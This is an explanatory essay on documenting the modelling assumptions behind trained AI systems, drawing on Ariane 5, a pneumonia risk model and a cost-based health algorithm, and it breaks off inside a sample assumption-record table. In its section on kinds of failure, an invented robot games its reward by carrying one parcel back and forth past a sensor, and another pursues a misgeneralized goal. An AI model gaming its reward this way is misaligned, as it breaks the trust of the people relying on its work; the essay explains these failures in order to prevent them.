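# Recording the modelling assumptions behind a trained AI system, and tracing later failures to them

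## What a modelling assumption is, and how a system fails when one is false

A modelling assumption is something the builders of an AI system take to be true about its data, training objective or place of use, and on which the system's good behaviour depends. Someone who trains a model to spot pedestrians in camera images assumes that the training photographs resemble the images the camera will capture on the road, and that people labelled the pedestrians in them correctly. If either assumption is false, the model can fail even if the code is correct. An assumption record is a maintained list of these assumptions, with the grounds for each, its test and the decisions that depend on it. Builders can use it to check their assumptions before release and, after a failure, to look for the one that was false.

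The problem is older than machine learning. Software and safety engineers have argued about hidden assumptions for decades, and they often cite the loss of a rocket in 1996.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course less than 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had reused this system from Ariane 4 with its software almost unchanged.

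The software included a routine that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a feature that let the launch team restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The routine calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that maximum. The conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main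 computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The Board found that the designers had justified this assumption, although people often say nobody stated it. The designers had analysed every operation that might raise such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four but left three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this. But the source code did not refer to the justification, and in the many project documents the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out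 of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault.

### How assumptions connect software to the world

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, offers a compact way to describe this kind of failure. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). It uses three sorts of statement:

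- A requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use.
- A specification, S, is what the machine must do, in terms of the inputs and outputs it actually has.
- A domain assumption, D, is something true of the world whatever the machine does.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the paper, uses the grammarians' words for the difference: requirements and specifications are optative (they express wishes), while domain assumptions are indicative (they state facts). If the engineers have done their job, then

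D, S ⊨ R

which means that in any situation where D and S both hold, R holds too.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the controller can't observe the car's position directly. It can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The engineer therefore assumes that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. Under these assumptions, the specification can simply be to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, and the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears and the car travels 12 inches instead of 8, the controller still meets its specification, but the car stops 3.75 inches too high.

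This gives a rule for diagnosis. If S was met and R failed, then either some statement in D was false or R never followed from D and S. The second case usually means an assumption was missing, since adding the missing premise can always repair the deduction. Jackson requires that R follow "with no further knowledge of the environment"; otherwise the claim that S brings about R is another assertion about the world and should be recorded with the rest.

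On Ariane 5, one false statement in D was that horizontal bias would stay small for as long as the routine ran. Another was that software errors would come from random hardware faults, which a healthy backup could cover. The rule that any software error should shut the unit down depended on this assumption, but both units ran identical software, so a design error would shut down both. The Board also criticised this rule and the habit behind it of presuming software correct until shown to be at fault.

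The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) adds the condition that the program as written must satisfy S. A coding error breaks this condition without affecting D. For example, the specification might call for an alert after 30 seconds, but the program waits 120. Judging as an experienced teacher rather than from measurements, Kästner observes that engineers put most of their effort into coding errors, for which they have plenty of testing tools, while false assumptions seem to be the more pressing problem in discussions of safety and fairness.

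The existing measurements are shaky because an investigator who already knows the outcome can blame nearly any accident on a missing assumption, since adding a premise can repair any failed deduction. Johnson and Holloway make this complaint about accident research in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*. They cite a study in which researchers attributed 24% of more than 1,000 bug reports to requirements, and an earlier one in which the figure was 8% of more than 16,000. They attribute the difference to the two classification schemes. They also discuss a jet engine that shut down in flight. An investigator could stop at a wrong assumption about how memory cells fail, but that explains the loss of only one of two redundant control channels. The other had probably failed because of cracked solder joints, which no revised assumption about memory would fix. Their warning applies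 to assumptions reconstructed after an accident, and much less to a belief that the builders wrote down, with its test, before anything went wrong.

### Why a trained model makes this harder

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the relation to an automatic braking system with two parts. A trained model detects pedestrians in camera images, and an ordinary program brakes when the model reports a pedestrian within a set distance. R is that the car doesn't hit pedestrians. D includes the statement that pedestrians are visible to the camera. The braking program's specification fits on one line.

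The specification "detect every pedestrian" states a goal in the world, but it doesn't say how to identify a pedestrian from the pixels the detector receives. Nobody knows how to write a rule for doing that, so the engineers trained a model instead. Kästner contrasts a function that computes tax deductions, whose documentation can cite the tax code, with one that transcribes speech, whose documentation can say little more than "return the text spoken". The engineers specify a dataset, a loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors in training), an architecture and a confidence threshold, and the training run produces the behaviour.

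So the rule for diagnosis no longer gives a useful answer. Suppose the car misses a child in clear daylight. The child was visible, so the assumption in D held. If S means "detect every pedestrian", then S was not met, but nobody seriously expected a trained detector to meet it. It is more useful to say that the builders were relying on an assumption absent from D, that the training images contained enough figures as small in the frame as a child. Bennaceur and colleagues, who found missed children in simulation, distinguish this case from fog, where the written assumption about visibility is false.

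For a trained system, the list of assumptions must cover the training data and the training objective as well as the sensors and the road.

### Five kinds of modelling assumption

*Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) describes two ways to sort assumptions, on a scale from implicit and undocumented to explicit and documented, and separately into valid and invalid. The scale doesn't measure whether the people who need an assumption can see it, and Ariane 5 shows that they may not, even when it is explicit, agreed and documented. Sorting assumptions by subject is more practical for finding them. The table does this for Kästner's example of a smartwatch that detects when an elderly wearer has fallen and calls for help. All the rows except the one on the training objective also come from Kästner.

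| What the assumption is about | What the builders take to be true | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Data-generating process: the events, measurements and selections that produced the training data | Falls recorded in one network of senior homes represent the falls of future customers | Many customers live in their own homes |
| Labels and proxies | A wearer who cancels the alert did not fall | Some wearers fall, feel embarrassed and cancel |
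| Relationships between features | A given pattern of acceleration means a fall | Plush carpet changes the pattern |
| Training objective | The model with the fewest errors is the best one for wearers | A missed fall does far more harm than a false alarm, and the error count treats them alike |
| Conditions of use | The watch is on its owner's wrist | Wearers annoyed by false alarms leave it off while gardening |

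A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Proxies also cause trouble in systems that don't use machine learning. In 1993 a Lufthansa airliner overran the runway in Warsaw because its software blocked the thrust reversers, which help to slow a plane after landing. According to Kästner, the designers wanted to block them whenever the plane was in the air. No sensor measures this directly, so they had the software treat the plane as landed if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. On a wet runway in strong wind, several seconds passed after touchdown before either condition was met.

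The kinds overlap. The carpet example could also go in the top row, since nobody collected data from carpeted homes. Assumptions can also stop being true after release, sometimes because of the system itself, as with the gardeners. Some hold in one place and fail in another. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a door lock that relies on people remembering their passwords and keeping them secret. The lock may work well in an office but fail completely in a care home.

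### Kinds of failure

Four terms for what goes wrong are easy to confuse, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A company uses rewards to train a robot to carry parcels to a loading dock, which is always at the north end of the training warehouse.

**Coding error.** The specification tells the robot to recharge when its battery falls to 5%, and a slip in the program makes it recharge at 50%. The program departs from what its authors meant to write. This breaks no modelling assumption. (If the slip is in the code that computes the reward, the cause is a coding error and the result is a specification failure.)

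In a **specification failure**, the label, loss or reward does not express what people wanted, and the model learns from it anyway. For example, the company rewards the robot each time a parcel passes a sensor at the dock, and the robot learns to carry one parcel back and forth past the sensor. The false assumption is about the training objective, or about labels and proxies, as when developers train a model to predict the cost of a patient's care and use the prediction as a measure of medical need. "Specification" here means the objective the builders set, which is only one part of S.

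**Distribution shift** is a difference between the inputs or relationships a model encounters in use and those in its training data. It breaks assumptions about the data-generating process, relationships between features, or conditions of use. For example, the company moves the robot to a dimmer warehouse, where it misjudges distances and drops things. A model may still work well after a shift, so the shift itself does not count as a failure.

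**Goal misgeneralization** occurs when a system learns a different goal from the intended one and pursues it competently in a new situation. Suppose a robot is trained to carry parcels to a warehouse's dock, which is at the north end in every training run. In a new warehouse with the dock at the south end, the robot carries every parcel, quickly and without damage, to the north wall. The reward was correct on every training run, but it fit both goals because "at the dock" and "at the north end" always coincided. The false assumption was about the relationship between these two features. The builders assumed, probably without noticing, that the reward could only be teaching the robot about the dock.

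The builders make two inferences, and it matters which one fails. The first is that a model which scored well in training will go on scoring well in use. The second is that a model which scores well in use gives people what they want. In a specification failure, the second inference is false. The first is false for both the robot at the north wall and the robot that drops parcels in the dark, though only the robot at the north wall has kept its skills.

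### Assumptions, requirements and limitations

Practitioners don't distinguish between these words. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who work on machine learning systems and found that they meant quite different things by "assumption". Following the philosophy of argument, the paper defines an assumption as a premise that someone relies on to reach a conclusion. This definition fits the relation between D, S and R well, with R as the conclusion.

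Mothilal and colleagues also describe how a premise can be overlooked once people call it something else. It may become a "requirement" because a person or team with authority vouches for it, or a "limitation" because the team can't do anything about it. Nobody is likely to examine it again under either name.

A requirement is something the builders have to bring about, while an assumption is something they rely on being true of the world or the data. "The car brakes for pedestrians" is a requirement, and "pedestrians are visible at braking distance" is an assumption. If the team decides to fit a thermal camera so that people show up in the dark, part of that assumption becomes a requirement, and the team should update the record.

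A limitation is a warning to the user, such as "performance may degrade in poor weather". There is usually an assumption behind it (nobody will run the system in thick fog), but the warning leaves out what depends on that assumption and who is responsible for making sure it holds. Readers learn to skip such warnings. One data scientist told Mothilal and colleagues that the safety reports published with large language models were just "terms and conditions". The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board called for something stricter, a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device. That declaration would have set out the operating restrictions that followed from how the engineers had built the device, and someone could have compared them with Ariane 5's trajectory.

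### What people did and what they believed

A provenance record logs what people did in training: the data versions, rewards, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). An assumption record logs what they believed at the time. The Ariane source code was in effect a provenance record without an assumption record. Readers could see that some variables were protected and others were not, but the reason was recorded outside the code.

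A training log may show that an engineer deleted a few thousand blurred images before the final run. It is unlikely to include the engineer's belief that the blur came from a faulty camera, when fog caused much of it. An investigator needs both pieces of information to trace a failure. The log alone is enough to repeat the run but gives no particular reason to suspect the deletion, and knowing only the belief would not reveal which images were missing.

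Software can record most of a model's provenance automatically during training, but a person has to write down the assumptions, and interviews by Mothilal and colleagues suggest that people do this badly. Some interviewees noted assumptions offhand in change logs, and teams rarely updated the documents after acting on an assumption. A couple of interviewees mentioned dedicated "assumptions trackers", but one participant said these held little beyond a simple description and the name of whoever had to deal with it. A technical lead described rewriting an assumption several times to get it down to one clear sentence, then forgetting what the sentence was about. The Board recommended giving Ariane's justification documents the same attention as its code and finding better ways to keep the two consistent.

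## Finding the assumptions: data, proxies and relationships between features

Teams find it hard to list their assumptions when asked, because something they rely on every day doesn't feel like an assumption. More specific questions help, and they differ for data, proxies and relationships between features. Most of the worked examples come from medicine, where researchers can sometimes check a model's scores against how ill the patients were.

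### Who is missing, and who chose to measure

Training data depend on people's decisions about whom to observe, what to measure and how to treat the people they observed. Any of these decisions can create a pattern that a model learns.

Teams that build models from hospital records often drop patients with too little data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied the effect of this in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. They compared the amount of data on each patient with the anaesthetists' rating of that patient's health, on a scale where class 1 means healthy and class 4 means a severe, life-threatening disease. Patients in class 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1. A rule that keeps only patients with plenty of results therefore mostly removes healthy people, and anyone who then uses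 the model on the general public is assuming that their absence doesn't matter.

Each recorded result exists because somebody ordered a test. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when staff order a test predicts whether the patient will die, in some cases better than the result does. Hospitals take routine blood samples early in the morning, so a test at an odd hour often means someone was worried. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to staff sampling the sicker patients more intensively.

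In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, the researchers ask these questions about their own data. They note that doctors test sicker patients more often and order many tests because they already suspect a problem. Their university hospital sees unusually complex cases, and the data include no healthy people. Patients who survive longer also contribute more test sequences, which they partly offset by capping the number per patient. They conclude that their predictions apply only to cancer patients in clinical care.

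It is harder to see how earlier decisions shaped the outcomes themselves. The best-known example is a model for pneumonia.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived.

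The project was also trying out a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the researchers asked them about it at the next project meeting. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the doctors thought it over and decided the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma pay attention to their breathing and come in early, and hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. (The 2015 paper states the intensive-care explanation as fact. In the 2017 account it is what the doctors thought probable.)

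The labels here were correct, since they recorded whether each patient had died or survived. The false assumption was that these outcomes showed how patients would do if a hospital sent them home. A hospital that acted on the model might have withheld the care that had made asthma look low-risk.

The researchers could have repaired the asthma problem in the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. They decided against using the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to predict a lower risk for them as a result. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

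### Drawing the causes and reading the gaps

A causal diagram can help find such problems before training. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes it as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows are causal connections. For the pneumonia data, one arrow runs from asthma to death, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Another runs from asthma to intensive care, and a third from intensive care to death.

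Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a much stronger claim than including one. An arrow from asthma to care allows for a direct effect of any size, even a tiny one, while omitting it assumes there is no direct effect. A team can therefore treat the missing arrows in its diagram as a list of assumptions and ask why anyone believes each one.

Some invented numbers show how much one gap can matter. Suppose 90% of patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and the other 10% get ordinary care, where 20% die. Among patients without asthma, 20% go to intensive care, where 4% die, and 80% get ordinary care, where 10% die. Asthma makes things worse under either kind of care. But overall 6.5% of the patients with asthma die, against 8.8% of the others. A model that doesn't know about the care learns

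P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, care) × P(care | asthma)

where the sum runs over the kinds of care. The hospital needs a different quantity, P(death | asthma, do(care = ordinary)), where "do" means that the hospital sets the care itself instead of observing what doctors chose. Even the 20% in the example may be too low an estimate of this. The doctors presumably gave ordinary care to the asthmatic patients who looked least ill, which adds another arrow, from severity to care.

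The table lists some arrows that a team might have left out of the pneumonia diagram.

| Arrow left out | What the gap asserts | What the project's data and doctors suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma → care received | Staff treat patients with asthma like anyone else | False: they usually went straight to intensive care |
| Asthma → time of arrival | Patients with asthma come to hospital no sooner than others | Probably false |
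| How ill the patient looks → whether staff measure blood urea | Missing results are spread evenly over the sick and the well | Apparently false: the model gave a lower risk to patients with no measurement |
| Age → care received | Staff treat a patient of 87 as they would treat one of 84 | Unknown: predicted risk jumps at about 86, which could reflect different treatment or a quirk of the model |

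The team usually can't tell from the training data whether an arrow belongs in the diagram. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a dataset about work visas. Without further assumptions, data from a world where an applicant's religion affects the decision can look identical to data from a world where it doesn't. The reason for leaving out an arrow therefore has to come from experts or from an experiment, such as showing doctors two profiles that differ only in the patient's name. If neither is possible, the team can at least work out how much its conclusions would change if the omitted effect were as large as anyone thinks plausible.

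The pneumonia dataset had 46 features, which makes 1,035 pairs, and no team will discuss them all. A team can sensibly start with the arrows into the label and into the decision to record something, because errors there affect everything the model learns.

### Correlations that would vanish in use

A team can also start from the features and ask why each one predicts the outcome in the training data, and whether that reason will still hold once people act on the model. Asthma predicted survival because of how hospitals treated patients who had it. A hospital that followed the model would have stopped treating them that way, and the correlation would have disappeared. Testing on held-out patients couldn't have exposed this, because they had received the same care as the patients in the training set.

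If the model is simple enough, the team can read the correlations off it. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds up separate contributions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is death, g converts its probability to log odds, β₀ sets the baseline risk, and each f is a curve for one feature or a map for a pair of features, which doctors can look at on a page. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is hard to interpret. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce accuracy on this problem.

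The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana adds heart disease as another example, and believes that the 1990s neural network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease.

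The plots also revealed an assumption about the data that the column names didn't show. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. None had a recorded value between 40 and 120. Whoever built the dataset had entered zero when staff didn't measure the heart rate or assumed it was normal.

In 2017 Caruana recommended keeping a feature with a bad correlation and editing what the model had learned from it. Caruana and colleagues had listed deleting the feature among the possible repairs for a neural network in 2015, but by 2017 Caruana thought that wouldn't solve the problem. The later advice seems right to me, obvious cases aside. If asthma were deleted, a network could still recover much of the same information from wheezing, which was also among the 46 features.

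Whether a correlation is harmful depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths should keep the correlation between asthma and survival, since asthmatic patients will go on getting good care and surviving. The same prediction is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit. Each recorded assumption about features therefore needs to include the model's intended use.

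Models get harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues had 3,956 features for a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six largest contributions to the prediction for each of three patients, rather than trying to go through the whole model. A pedestrian detector takes in pixels instead of named features, so its builders have to guess at the correlations from what they know about how people collected the images.

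### When the label stands in for something else

In the pneumonia data, the label was at least what the doctors cared about. Often the label is only a proxy, because nobody can observe the thing of interest directly. For such cases, Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow the social sciences' distinction between a construct and its operationalisation. A construct is an abstraction, such as medical need or teaching ability, that people can only infer from other things. Its operationalisation is the way someone chooses to measure it.

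A simple proxy can contain more than one assumption. If a team uses income to measure socioeconomic status, it assumes that status and income are the same (s = i) and that the income on record is the true income (î = i). The second assumption failed in Universal Credit, a British benefits system, which added up the wages paid into a claimant's account over a month that began when the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

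An easy check, which Jacobs and Wallach call test–retest reliability, would have caught this. It involves measuring again when the construct hasn't changed and seeing whether the result stays the same. Moving the start of the month by a few days would have changed the claimant's apparent income. The same check casts doubt on software that rates teachers by changes in their students' test scores, which gave one experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

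A measure can be perfectly stable and still measure the wrong thing, as a widely used American health algorithm did.

### Cost as a proxy for medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these products, which predicted each patient's medical costs and treated the prediction as a measure of need.

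The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had access to the software's inputs, scores and training objective, along with data on the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get all of this. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict total spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

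The software worked by its own standard, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

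The reason was that Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, jobs or child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but their data don't separate them. In causal-diagram terms, the builders had included only one arrow into cost, the one from illness.

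To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models on the same patients, changing only what each model had to predict. For each model, they then looked at the patients held back from training whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
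|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with a modest loss of accuracy in predicting cost. This is good evidence about the cause, because everything else stayed the same. The paper's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a change of label. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin.

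The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers then suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A health system might also have assumed that doctors would correct the software's mistakes, since they made many of the enrolment decisions. But doctors hardly corrected them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores.

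The repair left another assumption in place. The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need. Cost was therefore a proxy for need, which was itself a proxy for benefit. Using a better label for need does not test whether the sickest patients gain the most from extra nursing.

### Seven tests of a proxy

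Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity and apply several of them to this case. The entries below on convergent and hypothesis validity apply their definitions to the figures from Obermeyer and colleagues.

| Validity | Question to ask | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | Yes: sicker patients cost more on average |
| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct and nothing else? | No: cost also depends on access to care |
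| Convergent | Does it agree with measures of the same construct that people have already validated? | It agrees with rival products, but they predict cost too |
| Discriminant | Does it track something it shouldn't? | Yes: it tracks access to care, and through that, race |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Unequally: the same score goes with worse health in Black patients |
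| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people already know about the construct? | Weakly: Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions on average, but only 12% higher costs |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier white patients |

Cost passes the easiest test, which helps explain why so many people accepted it. Convergent validity can mislead. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so a team that checked its product against that comparison would have felt reassured. Jacobs and Wallach give the same warning about software that predicts reoffending from arrests and whose predictions match those of other software that also uses arrests.

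The more revealing tests need a second measurement of the construct, but teams often use a proxy because they have no other measurement. Obermeyer and colleagues could run these tests only because they had linked the insurance claims to medical records. For a team without such data, content validity is the most useful test because it only requires working out carefully what else affects the proxy's value.

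Jacobs and Wallach chose cases in which the harm was already public. These cases make the tests easy to follow, but they don't show how often a team using the tests beforehand would find a bad proxy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also applies measurement theory, to language models that researchers use to grade text. Reward signals in language models can also be bad proxies.

### Supposing that the goal has failed

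Obstacle analysis, a method from requirements engineering, starts from a requirement rather than from data or labels. Engineers suppose that the running system fails to meet the requirement, and ask what would have to be true of the world for that to happen. They ask the same question of each answer until they reach a condition that somebody could check. The team has been assuming that this condition is false.

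For the health programme, the requirement might be that the patients who would benefit most get the places. Suppose a very sick woman doesn't get one. Her score must have been low because the software predicted low costs for her. A very sick person could have low costs if she rarely saw a doctor, perhaps because the clinic was far away or she couldn't take time off work. So the team has been assuming that equally sick patients use about the same amount of care, which it could check against medical records. Another branch starts from a patient who gets a place but doesn't benefit, and leads to the assumption that need predicts benefit.

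This example goes straight to the answer because the answer is already known. A real search would produce many branches that lead nowhere, and the team would have to decide which are worth checking. The method helps because people have to explain a failure, which many find easier than doubting a plan they like.

### Assumptions nobody can imagine being false

All of these methods depend on what the people using them know. A diagram leaves out any variable that nobody thought of, and an obstacle search ends when the team can't think of more explanations.

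After the asthma rule appeared in the pneumonia project, the researchers knew what kind of error to look for, and even guessed that pregnancy might produce another. They still didn't notice the same problem with chest pain or heart disease until they saw it in a readable model some twenty years later. They had found the asthma rule partly by luck, because one of the methods they were testing happened to produce rules in plain language.

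The health programme's team did not know that health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs, though outside researchers had known this for at least two decades. Kusner and Loftus recommend building models with social scientists and the people the models will affect, which would help in a case like that. It helps less when the outsiders share the team's assumption, as the partners on Ariane 5 did when they agreed that horizontal bias would stay small.

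### Language models as assumption finders

A team can consult a language model as an inexpensive outside reviewer. The model has been trained on a great deal of text, presumably including the research on health spending and race. But most of the published tests use tasks that are easier than finding an assumption a whole team has missed.

*An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions* (Yang, Liang and Ma, 2024) tested whether models could recognise assumptions in developers' messages and code changes on GitHub. ALBERT, a small model trained for the task, reached an F1 score of 0.96, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.89 without such training. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that really are assumptions with the share of all assumptions that the model flags, and 1 is perfect.) Such models could help a team collect assumptions scattered through its notes, but can't find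 those that nobody wrote down.

*AssumptionMiner* (2026) addresses unstated assumptions in code that a language model writes. The model produces the program along with a list of the choices it made that the instructions didn't specify, so nobody has to reconstruct them later. The six categories of assumptions cover matters such as data formats, error handling and security, but not where training data came from or what a label stands for.

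The most direct test is *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026), which defines the hidden assumptions of a requirement as everything a competent software architect would need to assume to build it correctly, beyond what the requirement states. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, scored an F1 of 0.62 at finding these assumptions when the researchers simply asked it to. The score rose to 0.79 when they first picked out the vague words for it and had it reason step by step. A program that looked up vague words in a list scored 0.46.

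These scores are hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues call their reference answers manual in one place, but in the procedure they describe, a language model writes them. A find counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with one of those answers. So the 0.79 may largely measure how well one language model agrees with another, and it is weak evidence of how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

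The method is also poorly suited to finding the failures described here. It searches for ambiguous terms such as "quickly" and "securely", and returns the requirement unchanged if it finds none. It would not flag "Predict each patient's total medical costs for next year", because the wording is clear.

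## Writing an assumption so that it can be shown false

A team has to write down each assumption it finds so that somebody else, perhaps years later, can tell whether it is true. Many written assumptions don't allow this. A common one, "The data is representative", is so vague that hardly any finding could contradict it.

### "The data is representative"

Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft template for British government analysts, gives "data is representative for the population" as a sample assumption. A reader can't check this, because it doesn't say which population, in what respect the data match it, or how closely they must match. Data on patients might match the public by age but leave out most people who live far from a clinic. If someone pointed this out, the analyst who wrote the assumption could reply that the data are representative in the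 ways that matter.

Here is a version that could turn out to be false (its numbers are illustrative, as are those in the patient-ranking example below):

> The share of patients aged 75 or over in the training data is within 2 percentage points of their share among the people the model will score in 2027.

This statement specifies a population, a variable and a tolerance. If the shares turn out to be 14% and 19%, the assumption was false. It also covers much less than the original sentence, so the team will need other statements like it, perhaps one about distance from a clinic. To write them, the team has to decide which patient characteristics could change the model's results, a decision it can skip if it only writes "representative".

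An AI governance architect interviewed by Mothilal and colleagues drew a similar distinction between making an assumption visible and explaining it. Documents on language models often say that the data were good because the model scored well. An explanation would define "good", for example as having no outliers, and describe how to check the data against that definition.

A statement can be testable without a number. For example, "Nobody changes a label after a doctor has signed it off" is false if even one label was changed after sign-off.

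### What else an entry needs

An entry should state the assumption, what it supports and the reasons for believing it. It should also include a test with a threshold, what the team will do if the test fails, the entry's owner and date, and the version of the model it applies to.

The British template has fields for the basis of each assumption, a numerical value with a range, the dates of the last and next reviews, any other assumptions it depends on, and the line of code where it applies. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guidance on how British officials should check their analysis, adds who made the assumption and who signed it off. But the template has no field for the result that would show an assumption to be false, or for what the team should do if that result occurs.

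*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, fills this gap by listing what a team should specify for each condition it monitors: the assumption, the signal and how often to read it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem. The response needs a deadline because an alarm is useless if the response comes too late to prevent harm.

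The version matters because a statement can be true of one release and false of the next. Yang and colleagues describe developers who assumed that version 2.2.2 of Keras, a library for building neural networks, would run on version 1.3 of TensorFlow, the software underneath it. A Keras function used an argument that TensorFlow 1.3 did not have, so the programs failed. Safety claims have the same problem. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) meant to cover a model's "immediate successors" for four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises this limit as informal and recommends stating the model version, the context of use and measurable capability thresholds beyond which the argument no longer holds.

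### An entry for a model that ranks patients

Suppose a health plan uses a model like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and automatically offers extra nursing to everyone whose predicted cost is above the 97th percentile. The plan is assuming that patients with the same predicted cost are about equally ill. A full entry might look like this, with every name, date and number illustrative:

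| Field | Entry A-12 |
|---|---|
| Statement | At equal predicted cost, the average number of active chronic conditions differs between Black and white patients by less than 10% |
| Population | Adult members whose predicted cost is within one percentile of the enrolment cut-off |
| Supports | The decision to rank patients by predicted cost, and the claim that the sickest patients get the places |
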